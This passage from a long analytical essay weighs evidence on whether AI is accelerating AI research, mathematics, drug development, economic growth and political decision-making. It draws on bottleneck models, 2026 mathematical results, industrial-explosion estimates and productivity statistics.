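Jones's θ of −1 is still possible, however. With that value and Greenblatt's weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing, even unlimited labour would make research at most 1/0.45, or about 2.2, times as fast. Growth in training compute provides a third of AI progress and would continue at its old pace, so AI progress as a whole could be at most 1.8 times as fast. AI accounts for almost exactly that much of METR's doubling.

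The next year or two could therefore show which view is right. If Anthropic's pace rises to three or four times the old one without faster growth in computing, it will be very hard to argue that AI research has bottlenecks that strong. A pace that settles near twice the old one would support that claim. The threshold depends on the weights, which are only Greenblatt's judgment. If computing had a weight of 0.3, the limit would be about 2.6.

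Davidson also said that some important algorithms might work only at large scale. If so, researchers could discover them only as training runs grew, and extra thinking would not help much until then. METR did not find bottlenecks, which is slight evidence against this for the coming year.

He concluded that the evidence favours accelerating progress but that "it could still go either way". Even if the loop is too weak to keep progress accelerating, he expects the full automation of AI research to make progress much faster than it is now. In his first version, he estimated that it would be two to three times as fast.

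### Speed, numbers or ability

Cotra compares the uplift to a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. This describes the size of the effect but not its cause, so it does not directly confirm Nesov's argument. Researchers could get ten times as much done because Claude thinks fast, which is the effect Nesov had in mind, or because they can run many copies of it, or because it can now do work that it previously could not.

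Faster token generation probably did not start the acceleration. Claude Opus 5 runs commercially at roughly 53 tokens a second, hardly faster than the 50 that Erdil calculated for the models of early 2024. Anthropic may run its internal copies faster, but it has not published their speeds. The clearest change in October 2025 was that Claude became able to work for hours without getting stuck.

This fits Nesov's view that speed matters only when a model can do the work. Once Claude could find a fault in two hours that would have taken an engineer days, its speed also shortened the wait for the next step. An equally capable Claude running at a tenth of the speed would presumably have helped much less with such jobs.

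The number of copies of a model running at once matters as well as their speed. One Anthropic researcher told METR that the company was finding promising directions because people can "spam 10 ideas at Claude" and see which ones work. Testing ten ideas at once raises throughput but leaves serial speed unchanged. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster quoted by thezvi, guessed that AI companies use about 10,000 times as much computing to run their models as members of the public do. Much of that must go into running many copies, because no published hardware makes a single copy close to 10,000 times faster.

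The published evidence isn't enough to separate the effects of ability, speed and numbers. It is consistent with better ability having started the acceleration, and speed and numbers having determined how much Anthropic gained from it. Erdil could reasonably cite the result as a reason to watch throughput, and Nesov as a reason to watch for the moment when fast models become capable. An experiment that changed only the model's speed would give them better evidence.

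### Why AI research may not stand for other fields

AI research is close to the best case for a speedup from AI. Its experiments are programs, so an agent can write one, run it and read the result without touching equipment. Small tests may take only hours, and companies now train even complete models in quick succession. Anthropic finished training its three unreleased models within about four months, which gave its researchers three chances to learn from a full-scale result. A drug company that waits years for a trial might get one such chance in a decade.

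Results in AI research are also easy to measure. Researchers can test within a day whether a new training method has improved a model at programming, and the test score also serves as a target for the next AI system. Cancer researchers have no comparable test. A compound that kills tumour cells in a dish may do nothing for patients, and researchers find out only much later.

The supply of equipment differs too. Kwa estimated that computing for AI research grew about threefold a year, and that growth continued while AI was adding labour. Few biology departments expand their laboratories that quickly. If AI gave them ten times as much thinking, they would reach the limits of their equipment sooner than Anthropic did, even if their bottlenecks were equally strong.

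Pachocki noted that deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does, but that researchers have often missed simple insights for years, so he thought a rapid series of advances in pretraining was conceivable as soon as 2027. Biology may also have simple insights left to find, but a biologist who gets ten of them from Claude in an afternoon still has to grow the cells to test them.

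## What mathematics and the experimental sciences show

If slow steps such as experiments limit how far AI can speed up research, the fields with the fewest of them should speed up most. Pure mathematics has almost none, since mathematicians don't need cells, patients or particle accelerators, so Jones's model allows very large gains there and only modest ones in drug development. Developments in mathematics in late 2026 fit that prediction well. There is much less evidence from laboratories and hospitals, partly because they take a long time to produce it.

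### Half a year of solved problems

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a post on LessWrong, ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them and counted the solutions among the top 100. Thirty-two had come in the previous six months, from AI systems or from people relying heavily on them. That was more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025 put together, and the best earlier year had brought four.

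The old average was therefore below one problem a year, and the new pace is 64 a year, at least 70 times as fast. Measured by this list, decades of progress took a year, as Nesov expected. That pace can't last long, because the problems still open on the list would run out within 13 months. Models have become able to solve problems that had piled up for generations, and the initial surge would look much the same whether mathematics later settled at 70 times its old pace or only twice.

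A ranking by mentions also favours famous problems, whether or not much depends on them. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) instead ranks problems by having language models compare them in pairs and judge which matters more. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that one OpenAI release in October included 90 of these 500 problems. Both rankings suggest that AI has solved important problems as well as obscure ones, though neither is a vote of experts.

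djbinder found no support for some people's suspicion that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples, which can disprove a conjecture without adding much theory. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the results people had produced over the past decade.

The October release consisted of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on about 9 per cent of them. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the average solution took computing equivalent to three hours' reasoning by OpenAI's public models. At that rate, all 372 would take one model about 1,100 hours, or less than seven weeks without a break, excluding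 failed attempts. For 127 of the problems, OpenAI supplied code that lets a computer check the proof. It withdrew three of the other manuscripts the day after the release.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Two organisations behind Lean and its library declared it correct a day later, in an announcement quoted in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann Proof* (Singal, 2026). According to Port, in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, the work took about six weeks. Alpöge supplied the early strategy, and Claude later found several of the crucial steps.

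According to the same article, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. That adds up to about a century of agent time, but no single agent worked for more than 88 hours, so the result owes a great deal to running many agents at once as well as to the speed of each one.

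The change came so quickly that careful work from the summer is already out of date. In their August study of discovery records, *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), Cunningham and Rush checked five well-known lists of open problems. They found only three problems or parts of problems that AI had helped to solve that year, and called this weak evidence of an acceleration. They found no evidence of one in the matrix-multiplication exponent, which describes how quickly the work of multiplying two matrices grows with their size. Six improvements after 2010 had lowered the exponent by a total of 0.0024. Less than eight weeks after the study, OpenAI's release lowered it from about 2.371 to 2.25, fifty times as much as those six improvements combined.

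Counts of lesser problems are harder to interpret. In late November, a French student launched Left to Solve, a website where people put their own AI agents to work on open problems. Within days it reported 2,616 solutions. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* notes that many of the problems came from an encyclopedia of number sequences, and that the agents had sometimes proved a misstated version of the problem. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős changed from "open" to "solved" on a public list between January 2024 and August 2025, but people had solved some of them years earlier without the list's keeper knowing.

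### Solutions and understanding

Many mathematicians doubt that the number of solved problems is the right measure of progress. After the Navier–Stokes result, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest award in mathematics, warned in an open letter that AI companies could close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues have signed it. In their view, a hard problem is useful mainly for the ideas people come up with while they are stuck on it.

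*Could AI slow science?*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, describes a similar case that did not involve AI. As a young mathematician, William Thurston proved most of the leading theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. People advised students to avoid the field because Thurston was "cleaning it out", and it emptied, although he thought many good questions remained. His proofs were also hard to follow. Thurston believed that neighbouring fields would have advanced much faster if people had stayed.

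The effect on young mathematicians may already be visible. The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey* describes an October 2026 MIT survey of 268 early-career mathematicians. About 70 per cent said they had become less likely to stay in mathematics since mid-July, and 9 per cent said more likely. The respondents were stating their intentions just after a shock, and many may stay.

*The End of Mathematics* (Litt, 2026) describes how progress in mathematics could stall even with AI that is far better at it than people. Daniel Litt, a mathematician in Toronto, offered this as a story, not a prediction. In it, universities keep rewarding papers and theorems, so mathematicians let AI pick conjectures, resolve them and write up results that hardly anyone reads. Some of the story was already true in August. Three groups had produced very similar proofs of one conjecture at almost the same time, and OpenAI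 and Anthropic had each reproduced results that the other had announced. Economists represent such duplication with an exponent λ below 1, and these cases suggest that copies of AI researchers are also subject to it. Several colleagues also told Litt that they no longer discuss unfinished work, in case someone else uses a model to finish it first.

One argument for lasting progress is that people have already built on AI results. In May 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated disproof of the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem Erdős posed in 1946. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026) reports that mathematicians adapted the disproof's technique within a week to disprove another major conjecture. A theorem can also be useful to people who don't understand its proof. For example, mathematicians have shown that many statements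 are true if the Riemann hypothesis is, so a proof of the hypothesis makes all of them theorems at once.

The number theorist Frank Calegari considers OpenAI's manuscripts badly written and careless about crediting earlier work, but he thinks the fear of hollowed-out fields is exaggerated. According to News.at's *Mathematik und KI*, he argues that solving a field's central problems marks the edge of present knowledge and no more finishes the field than the periodic table finished chemistry. He expects choosing worthwhile problems to become more important than proving things. But in his own historical example, interest in finite simple groups fell after mathematicians completed their classification, even though rich questions remained.

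The loss of human understanding would slow mathematics as long as people choose the questions, because they have to absorb earlier answers first. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) reports being only about 50 per cent more productive with AI, even though it often does in minutes what used to take hours. Since "doing math" includes understanding it, dynomight expects understanding to limit the pace however good AI gets. So the speedup is 70-fold for famous problems solved but 1.5-fold for one person's mathematics, which includes learning. If AI starts to choose the questions too, human understanding will no longer limit how fast problems are solved, though mathematicians would then have lost much of what drew them to the subject.

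### Fields without laboratories that did not speed up

Cunningham and Rush's records cover several other fields that, like mathematics, consist almost entirely of thought and computing. These fields did not all change in the same way.

| Record | Earlier pace | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in OpenSSL (encryption software) | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August |
| Security flaws in Firefox (web browser) | 210 in 2025 | 342 by 4 August |
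| Strength of Stockfish (chess program) on fixed hardware | About 50 rating points a year | No clear change |
| Best solutions in MIPLIB (a library of optimisation problems) | Largest advances in 2019 and 2020 | No clear change |

Neither improving a chess program nor finding a security flaw in a browser requires laboratory work. Improvements to a chess program are also easy to check, because the new version can play thousands of games against an old one. Slow laboratory work and slow checking therefore can't explain why the discovery of security flaws accelerated and the improvement of chess programs did not. Cunningham and Rush suggest that people may have spent far more on AI to look for security flaws, that AI may be worse at optimisation, or that companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret, but they had no evidence to decide between these explanations. In August the matrix-multiplication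 exponent was listed as flat, as was the chess program Stockfish. The exponent's listing is now out of date, and some of the other records listed as flat may be too.

The speedup in mathematics shows that progress can become extremely fast where there are no slow steps. But removing slow steps isn't enough by itself, because AI must also be good at the work and someone must pay to apply it.

### Drugs and materials

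Drug development includes stages that thinking can't shorten. The question is how much of the total time those stages take.

Insilico Medicine used AI both to pick a protein to target in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, and to design rentosertib, a drug that blocks the protein. The company began in 2019 and had a candidate drug about 18 months later, although this stage commonly takes several years. The results of a trial with 71 patients appeared in June 2025, almost six years after the start, and a drug at that stage still needs larger trials. If the AI had found the molecule instantly, those results would have come about 18 months sooner, and the project would have reached that point only about 1.3 times as fast.

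AI can also shorten the paperwork and preparation between the laboratory and the first patient. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025), a study of an AI tool that drafts documents for regulators, cites an estimate by the consultants McKinsey that streamlining this stage could cut it from about 24 months to between 12 and 15. For a drug that takes ten years in all, that saving would make the whole project 8 to 11 per cent faster. Patients would benefit, but achieving a century of medical progress in a decade would require a tenfold increase in speed.

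Recent papers on clinical trials describe similar limits. *The Framework That Survives Bad Models* (2025) states as background, without measuring it, that AI has had little impact on drug development so far. *Digital Twins for Clinical Development* (2026) discusses computer models that predict how a patient would fare, which could eventually let companies run some trials partly in simulation. It concludes that the main gaps are in data and validation, and that more computing makes such models feasible but does not establish that they are medically valid. Companies need records that follow patients over time, and predictions that hold for patients unlike those in the records. Extra thinking would help companies use the records they have, but new records would still take as long to collect as the period they cover.

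So far, the optimists' evidence consists of forecasts, not completed projects. *The (R)evolution of Scientific Workflows in the Agentic AI Era* (2025) predicts discovery up to 100 times faster once AI agents can analyse results, adjust molecules and direct robots without waiting for people. In its example, years of work on a drug is cut to weeks, but this covers only finding and making the compound, so Jones's objection about AlphaFold applies here too.

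The most striking evidence on materials cannot be relied on. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024) reported that scientists at a large company discovered 44 per cent more materials after they began using an AI tool, and that patents and new products followed. In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the paper's author had been a doctoral student, said it had no confidence in the data or the findings. The self-driving laboratories that Adesiji and colleagues reviewed are better evidence, but the published comparisons cover single searches for a good recipe. They leave out the years a company spends learning to manufacture a material and finding out whether it lasts.

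None of this contradicts the idea that AI could make medicine advance several times faster. AI began solving famous mathematical problems in large numbers only about six months ago, and no drug that began with the same models could have completed its trials by now. Drug approvals in 2026 would therefore look ordinary whether the bottlenecks are strong or weak. The number of promising compounds entering their first human trials would change sooner, within perhaps two or three years, and a large rise would be the first good sign that faster early-stage work was reaching patients.

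### More papers without more progress

Until then, the most visible change in many sciences will be an increase in the number of papers, which is a poor guide to progress. Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, point out that the number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the measures they could find, stayed constant or slowed. They call this the "production-progress paradox".

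Progress is difficult to measure, so Narayanan and Kapoor collect several kinds of evidence. Scientists who compared Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones, despite the huge growth in funding and staff. About 90 per cent of the papers behind the 1970 Nobel prizes were less than 20 years old, but only half of those behind the 2015 prizes were. Each measure has faults; one index of how "disruptive" papers are, for instance, doesn't count AlphaFold as disruptive. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the evidence is much clearer for a slowdown relative to the money and people involved than for a slowdown in science as a whole.

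Economists usually explain these facts by saying that ideas get harder to find, which the exponent β represents in the idea production function. Narayanan and Kapoor think this explains only part of the slowdown, and they suspect that the growing number of papers is also a cause. Scientists can read only so many papers a year, so when more appear, they rely on the famous ones and overlook papers with unfamiliar ideas. Universities also hire and promote people for publishing often, which discourages long, risky projects.

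The effect of AI depends on which side of this disagreement is right. If ideas are simply getting harder to find, more thinking is the remedy, and AI can supply it. If an excess of papers is holding science back, AI will make things worse by making papers easier to write. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth. They also expect errors to spread. Even before chatbots, mistakes in using machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields.

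Monthly submissions to arXiv, the server where mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists post papers before journals review them, roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. Papers in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things, rose from 377 in January to 743 in July. On 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, explaining in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that its moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (Feng and Liu, 2026) describes a system called The AI Scientist that produces a paper for under $15, though many of its experiments fail because of coding errors.

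The best reply is that the important AI results in mathematics are solutions to problems, and only incidentally papers. djbinder counted answers to questions that mathematicians had been asking for years, so publishing ten times as many papers would not have raised the total. People can also rely on a proof in Lean before anyone has found time to read it. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected more broadly that they were writing about the language models of July 2025, while the forecasts they criticised concerned much more capable future systems. In mathematics, events have largely supported this objection.

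The reply is much weaker for biology and medicine. A paper in these fields usually reports evidence for a claim, and other scientists have to repeat the experiment or try the treatment to find out whether the claim is true. If AI writes ten plausible papers about the causes of a disease in the time it used to take to write one, a laboratory that can test one a year has more to choose from but still tests only one a year.

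## From faster discovery to a faster economy and faster politics

Premise 5 is that faster research speeds up the economy and public life. People buy thousands of different things, and AI will speed up research on some of them far more than on others. The effect on growth therefore depends on how the fast and slow parts of the economy combine.

### Fast and slow sectors

Jones describes a "double bottleneck". Within a field, slow research tasks hold back each new product. The economy also needs many different products, and those that improve slowly hold it back. He compares this to human health, which depends on many organs, so a cure for every cancer would still leave people exposed to heart disease, strokes and dementia.

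The economist William Baumol described the second bottleneck in the 1960s. Factories kept getting more productive, while a teacher or a string quartet needed as many hours as ever. Lessons and concerts therefore became more expensive compared with factory goods, and slow-improving activities like these took up a growing share of spending. The reverse happened to farming, which employed about 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 per cent now. Farms have become so productive that another tenfold improvement would save the country very little work.

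MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that overall progress follows the average field, not the slowest. At any one moment, economists do calculate growth as an average across sectors, weighting each by its share of spending. The disagreement is about how those shares change. If people keep spending the same share of their income on each sector, the average of the original growth rates remains a good guide to overall growth, even when some sectors grow much faster than others. But if people want the products in fixed proportions, the fast sectors' products become so cheap that they make up little of total spending, and overall growth falls towards the rate of the slow sectors.

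The table shows how an imaginary economy changes under each assumption. At first, half of its spending goes to a sector whose productivity grows by 20 per cent a year, and half to one whose productivity grows by 1 per cent.

| | Constant spending shares | Fixed proportions |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the 1st year | 10% | 10% |
| Growth in the 10th year | 10% | 4% |
| Growth in the 20th year | 10% | 1.6% |
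| Output per worker after 20 years | 6.8 times | 2.4 times |

The choice makes little difference in the first year but a very large one after twenty years. Farming fits the right-hand column better. But the slow sectors could speed up, because AI might learn to teach and robots might learn to nurse. MacAskill and Moorhouse are also measuring technological progress, not living standards, so a decade could count as fast by their measure even if housing and nursing care stayed as expensive as before.

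Jones thinks AI could still matter a great deal. Productivity growth of 1.8 per cent a year was enough to transform living standards after the Industrial Revolution. If AI raised it to 2.6 per cent, he calculates, people would be about 50 times richer in 150 years, compared with about 14 times richer at the old rate. The difference would be enormous by the 2170s, but each year would bring only as much growth as about 17 months did before.

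### Factories that build factories

The economy could also grow much faster without many new discoveries. A company that doubles its machines today usually needs more people to run them. If AI and robots could do all the work, including mining the metal and making the chips for more robots, industry could keep expanding without more workers. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this an "industrial explosion".

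Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, gives a detailed estimate of its speed in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He uses the American government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, to calculate how fast all these industries could grow together if they also produced their own robot workers.

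A version with only one industry shows how the method works. Let *a* be the fraction of its output that the industry uses up as materials and energy. Let *k* be the value of the buildings, machines and robots it needs for each unit of yearly output, and *d* the fraction of them that wears out each year. If the industry reinvests everything else it produces, its growth rate is

g = (1 − a)/k − d

With made-up values of 0.6 for *a*, 0.5 for *k* and 0.1 for *d*, the growth rate is 0.7, and output doubles in about a year. The formula has no separate term for workers, because the robots are part of *k*.

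Binder's full calculation also gives a doubling time of about a year, or well under two years if he allows for construction time. Robots and chips make up so little of total output that even a tenfold rise in their cost would not change the result much. Giving up fossil fuels would bring the doubling time closer to two years. Other proponents give similar figures, though some are much less precise.

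| Source | What doubles | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Industrial output at its fastest | A few years, or even months |
| *The industrial explosion* | Robots, with current physical technology | About a year |
| Binder | Physical output, with everything reinvested | About a year |
| Binder | Physical output, with half reinvested | 20 months |
| Binder | Electricity generation, starting from today's economy | 4 years, then 2 |

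The last row reflects how few capable robots today's economy has. Binder expects total production to take several years to double even if AI could do all human work tomorrow. *The industrial explosion*, an essay on the same idea, suggests that much of the early growth could come from people working under AI direction. It estimates that more productive workers would double physical output, better-run organisations would triple it, and more manual workers would double it again, for a roughly tenfold increase in total.

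The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, but production of some types is growing much faster. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that about 16,000 humanoid robots were made in 2025, with output doubling every six months. If that continued, factories would make about 16 million in 2030. But the trend starts from a tiny base, and a count of robots does not measure how much useful work they do.

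Binder accepts that Baumol's effect is real but thinks it does not matter here, because an economy of self-copying factories does not need singers or babysitters. That is a fair answer for physical output, which he deliberately measures instead of gross domestic product (GDP). But much of what people want could still become only slightly more plentiful. He also considers that robots might be unable to do some essential jobs. If people still had to do one task in 20, he argues, workers from the other 19 could move to it, so production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This assumes that displaced workers, such as lorry drivers, could learn the remaining task.

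The largest uncertainty is Binder's starting assumption that AI can do every job in the supply chain. He wrote in August that current systems were not close to this. If they got there, yearly doubling would multiply physical output about a thousandfold in a decade. Fast thinking plays almost no part in the calculation, which assumes no new technology and no particular speed of thought. The growth comes from more machines, as Erdil expects, so the calculation does not support Nesov's claim about serial speed.

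### The productivity figures for 2026

American productivity statistics show no such take-off yet. Mutikani's *US worker productivity surges in third quarter* reported that output per hour rose at an annualised rate of 3.6 per cent, well above economists' forecast of 2.8 per cent. But quarterly figures are volatile, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* put the increase over a full year at 2.1 per cent.

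The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that productivity has grown by 2.2 per cent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent a year between 2007 and 2019. Growth over the past year was no faster than the average since late 2019, a period that began three years before ChatGPT appeared.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the U.S. Federal Reserve, conclude that AI's effect on total productivity appears small so far and that the improvement since 2019 mostly began before generative AI spread. Most firms used AI lightly or not at all. The economists did most of their analysis in June, so it misses the latest models, and they think large and lasting effects are likely in the future.

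The information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres, may be an exception. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per worker there rose by 13.7 per cent in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.17 per cent in the whole economy. Productivity in the sector usually grows quickly, but its average growth since 2010 was only 7.68 per cent.

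The sector employs 1.8 per cent of American workers. Each produces about four times the national average, so the sector accounts for roughly 7 per cent of output. Six extra percentage points of growth there would add about 0.4 points to national productivity growth. Even that may overstate how much AI has helped the people who use it, because a new data centre full of expensive chips needs few staff and so raises output per worker by itself.

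AI's effect on spending is much easier to see. Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that the American economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4 per cent in the third quarter, while investment in computers and related equipment grew at 37.4 per cent. A new data centre adds to GDP when a company builds it, whether or not it later makes anyone more productive. But some of the money goes abroad to pay for imported chips, which don't count as American output.

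The economist Dean Baker thinks AI is taking resources from other investment. In *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026), he writes that spending on buildings other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025, and that businesses in several regions cannot find construction workers. Computer prices, which used to fall, rose at an annual rate of 13.1 per cent. Binder predicts that an industrial explosion would start in a similar way but on a far larger scale, with investors outbidding everyone else for machinery and builders. An ordinary investment boom would look much the same at this stage.

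### Discoveries that wait for people

A discovery shows up in the productivity figures only once someone uses it, and AI can now make some kinds of discovery faster than people can act on them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the software flaws its AI has found, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a critical review of the ledger by the security firm VulnCheck. By November, the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4 per cent had a recorded fix.

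Maintainers have to check that each flaw is real and write a repair that breaks nothing else, and then users have to install it. Some of the 4,866 flaws may have been reported recently, and others may be too minor to be urgent. Organisations with enough staff can fix flaws much faster. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more flaws in October than in any full year before 2026. This suggests that much of the backlog in the ledger comes from a shortage of maintainers' time, which money or better AI could relieve, rather than from a minimum time that repairs must take.

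Other delays are deliberate. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), the AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments. A doctor must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a doctor reviews the decisions afterwards, and after that doctors check a weekly sample.

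A faster AI would not get through these stages any sooner. Five hundred people with acne still have to ask for treatment, and doctors have to read the results. The pace reflects how much evidence Utah requires before it trusts the system, since the state could have chosen 50 patients or 5,000. Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines, and each successful trial may make the next one easier to approve.

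Binder argues that rules can slow automation but will rarely stop it, because the places that allow it will become much richer than those that don't. This argument is more convincing for factories than for medicine, because a robot factory can move to a neighboring state and still sell its goods in the one it left, while an AI that prescribes drugs needs permission wherever its patients live.

### A century of events in ten years

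MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the ten years after 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific is in late 1925, and astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum.

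By the rescaling argument, this would change nothing if people sped up tenfold too. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about uneven acceleration, in which technology speeds up but people do not. Leaders would then have less time to understand each new development, and more pressure to act. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the 1962 discussions and later wrote that if the group had needed to decide within 24 hours, it would probably have chosen a very different and much riskier course.

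The thought experiment shortens both the length of a crisis and the gap between one new problem and the next, but either can change without the other. The missile crisis lasted 13 days partly because ships needed days to reach Cuba and governments needed hours to exchange messages. Faster science would not have changed those times unless someone had used it to build faster ships, missiles or communications. Faster technological change shortens the gap between problems much more directly, which leaves officials less time for each problem even if no crisis gets shorter.

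Fixed political schedules would make rapid technological change harder to manage. If technology had advanced ten times as fast from 1925, a president who took office that year would have faced the technology of 1965, including nuclear weapons, antibiotics, satellites and the contraceptive pill, by the end of a four-year term. After Hiroshima, governments took 23 years to agree on a treaty to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. If they took as long during a tenfold acceleration, there would be 230 years' worth of technological progress before they reached an agreement.

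AI advisers could help officials keep up, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think this would solve only part of the problem. Elections would still come at fixed intervals, treaties might still take years to negotiate, and leaders would still have to understand the advice and trust it. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that security rules kept many British and American civil servants from using the best models for sensitive work.

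Governments could also slow the technology down, as Utah does on a small scale. This would be hardest if industry were growing as fast as Binder expects. If output doubled every year, a country that waited two years would face a rival producing four times as much, including weapons. Leaders would then have less time to decide and a stronger reason not to wait.

### Whether faster growth has brought more wars

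Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who worked with Erdil at Epoch AI, doubted that AI would speed up political events as it would technology. In an online exchange when GPT-4 was a leading model, he pointed out that wars had not become much more frequent as economic growth accelerated. The population had also grown, so people made many more decisions in total than in earlier centuries, and that had not brought more wars either.

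European history is evidence against expecting more wars simply because the economy is growing faster. Europe's major powers fought each other in most years of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, when their economies barely grew. The fastest growth in the continent's history came after 1945, when the same countries stopped fighting each other.

But wars are rare, so counting them is a poor way to detect small changes in their frequency. If major wars came at an average rate of five a century, chance alone would often produce anywhere from three to seven. Other causes may also have hidden an effect of growth. For example, nuclear weapons, which came from the same scientific progress that might otherwise have led to more conflict, probably made the great powers more cautious after 1945. They also made any war between those powers potentially far more destructive, which a count of wars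 doesn't measure.

Barnett's critic also made a more basic objection, that growth accelerated in the past without leaders thinking any faster. A large modern country has far more people than a medieval kingdom, but it still has only one government to decide on war, and its ministers' meetings probably take about as long. The critic expected AI to speed up thought roughly a thousandfold, whereas income per person had risen perhaps 10 to 30 times. We can therefore use history to test whether richer and larger societies fight more often, but not to learn what would happen if the people or machines making the decisions thought much faster.

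Barnett also argued that faster thinking alone need not lead to more wars. He imagined a society whose members think 100 times faster than we do but each make only one decision a century. He would expect it to have fewer wars than ours, because the number of decisions matters more than how fast people think between them. This is a good argument, but his example assumes that decisions become rare. Governments that used fast AI to plan and respond might make decisions more often.

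Whether they would want to depends partly on how they weigh speed against quality. Barnett expected people to prefer larger, slower models for the most important decisions, just as many users preferred GPT-4 to the faster GPT-3.5. He guessed that AI systems making such decisions would be no more than 10 to 100 times faster than people. He offered this as a reason to doubt a dramatic speedup, but Nesov concluded from the same range that decades would pass in a year.
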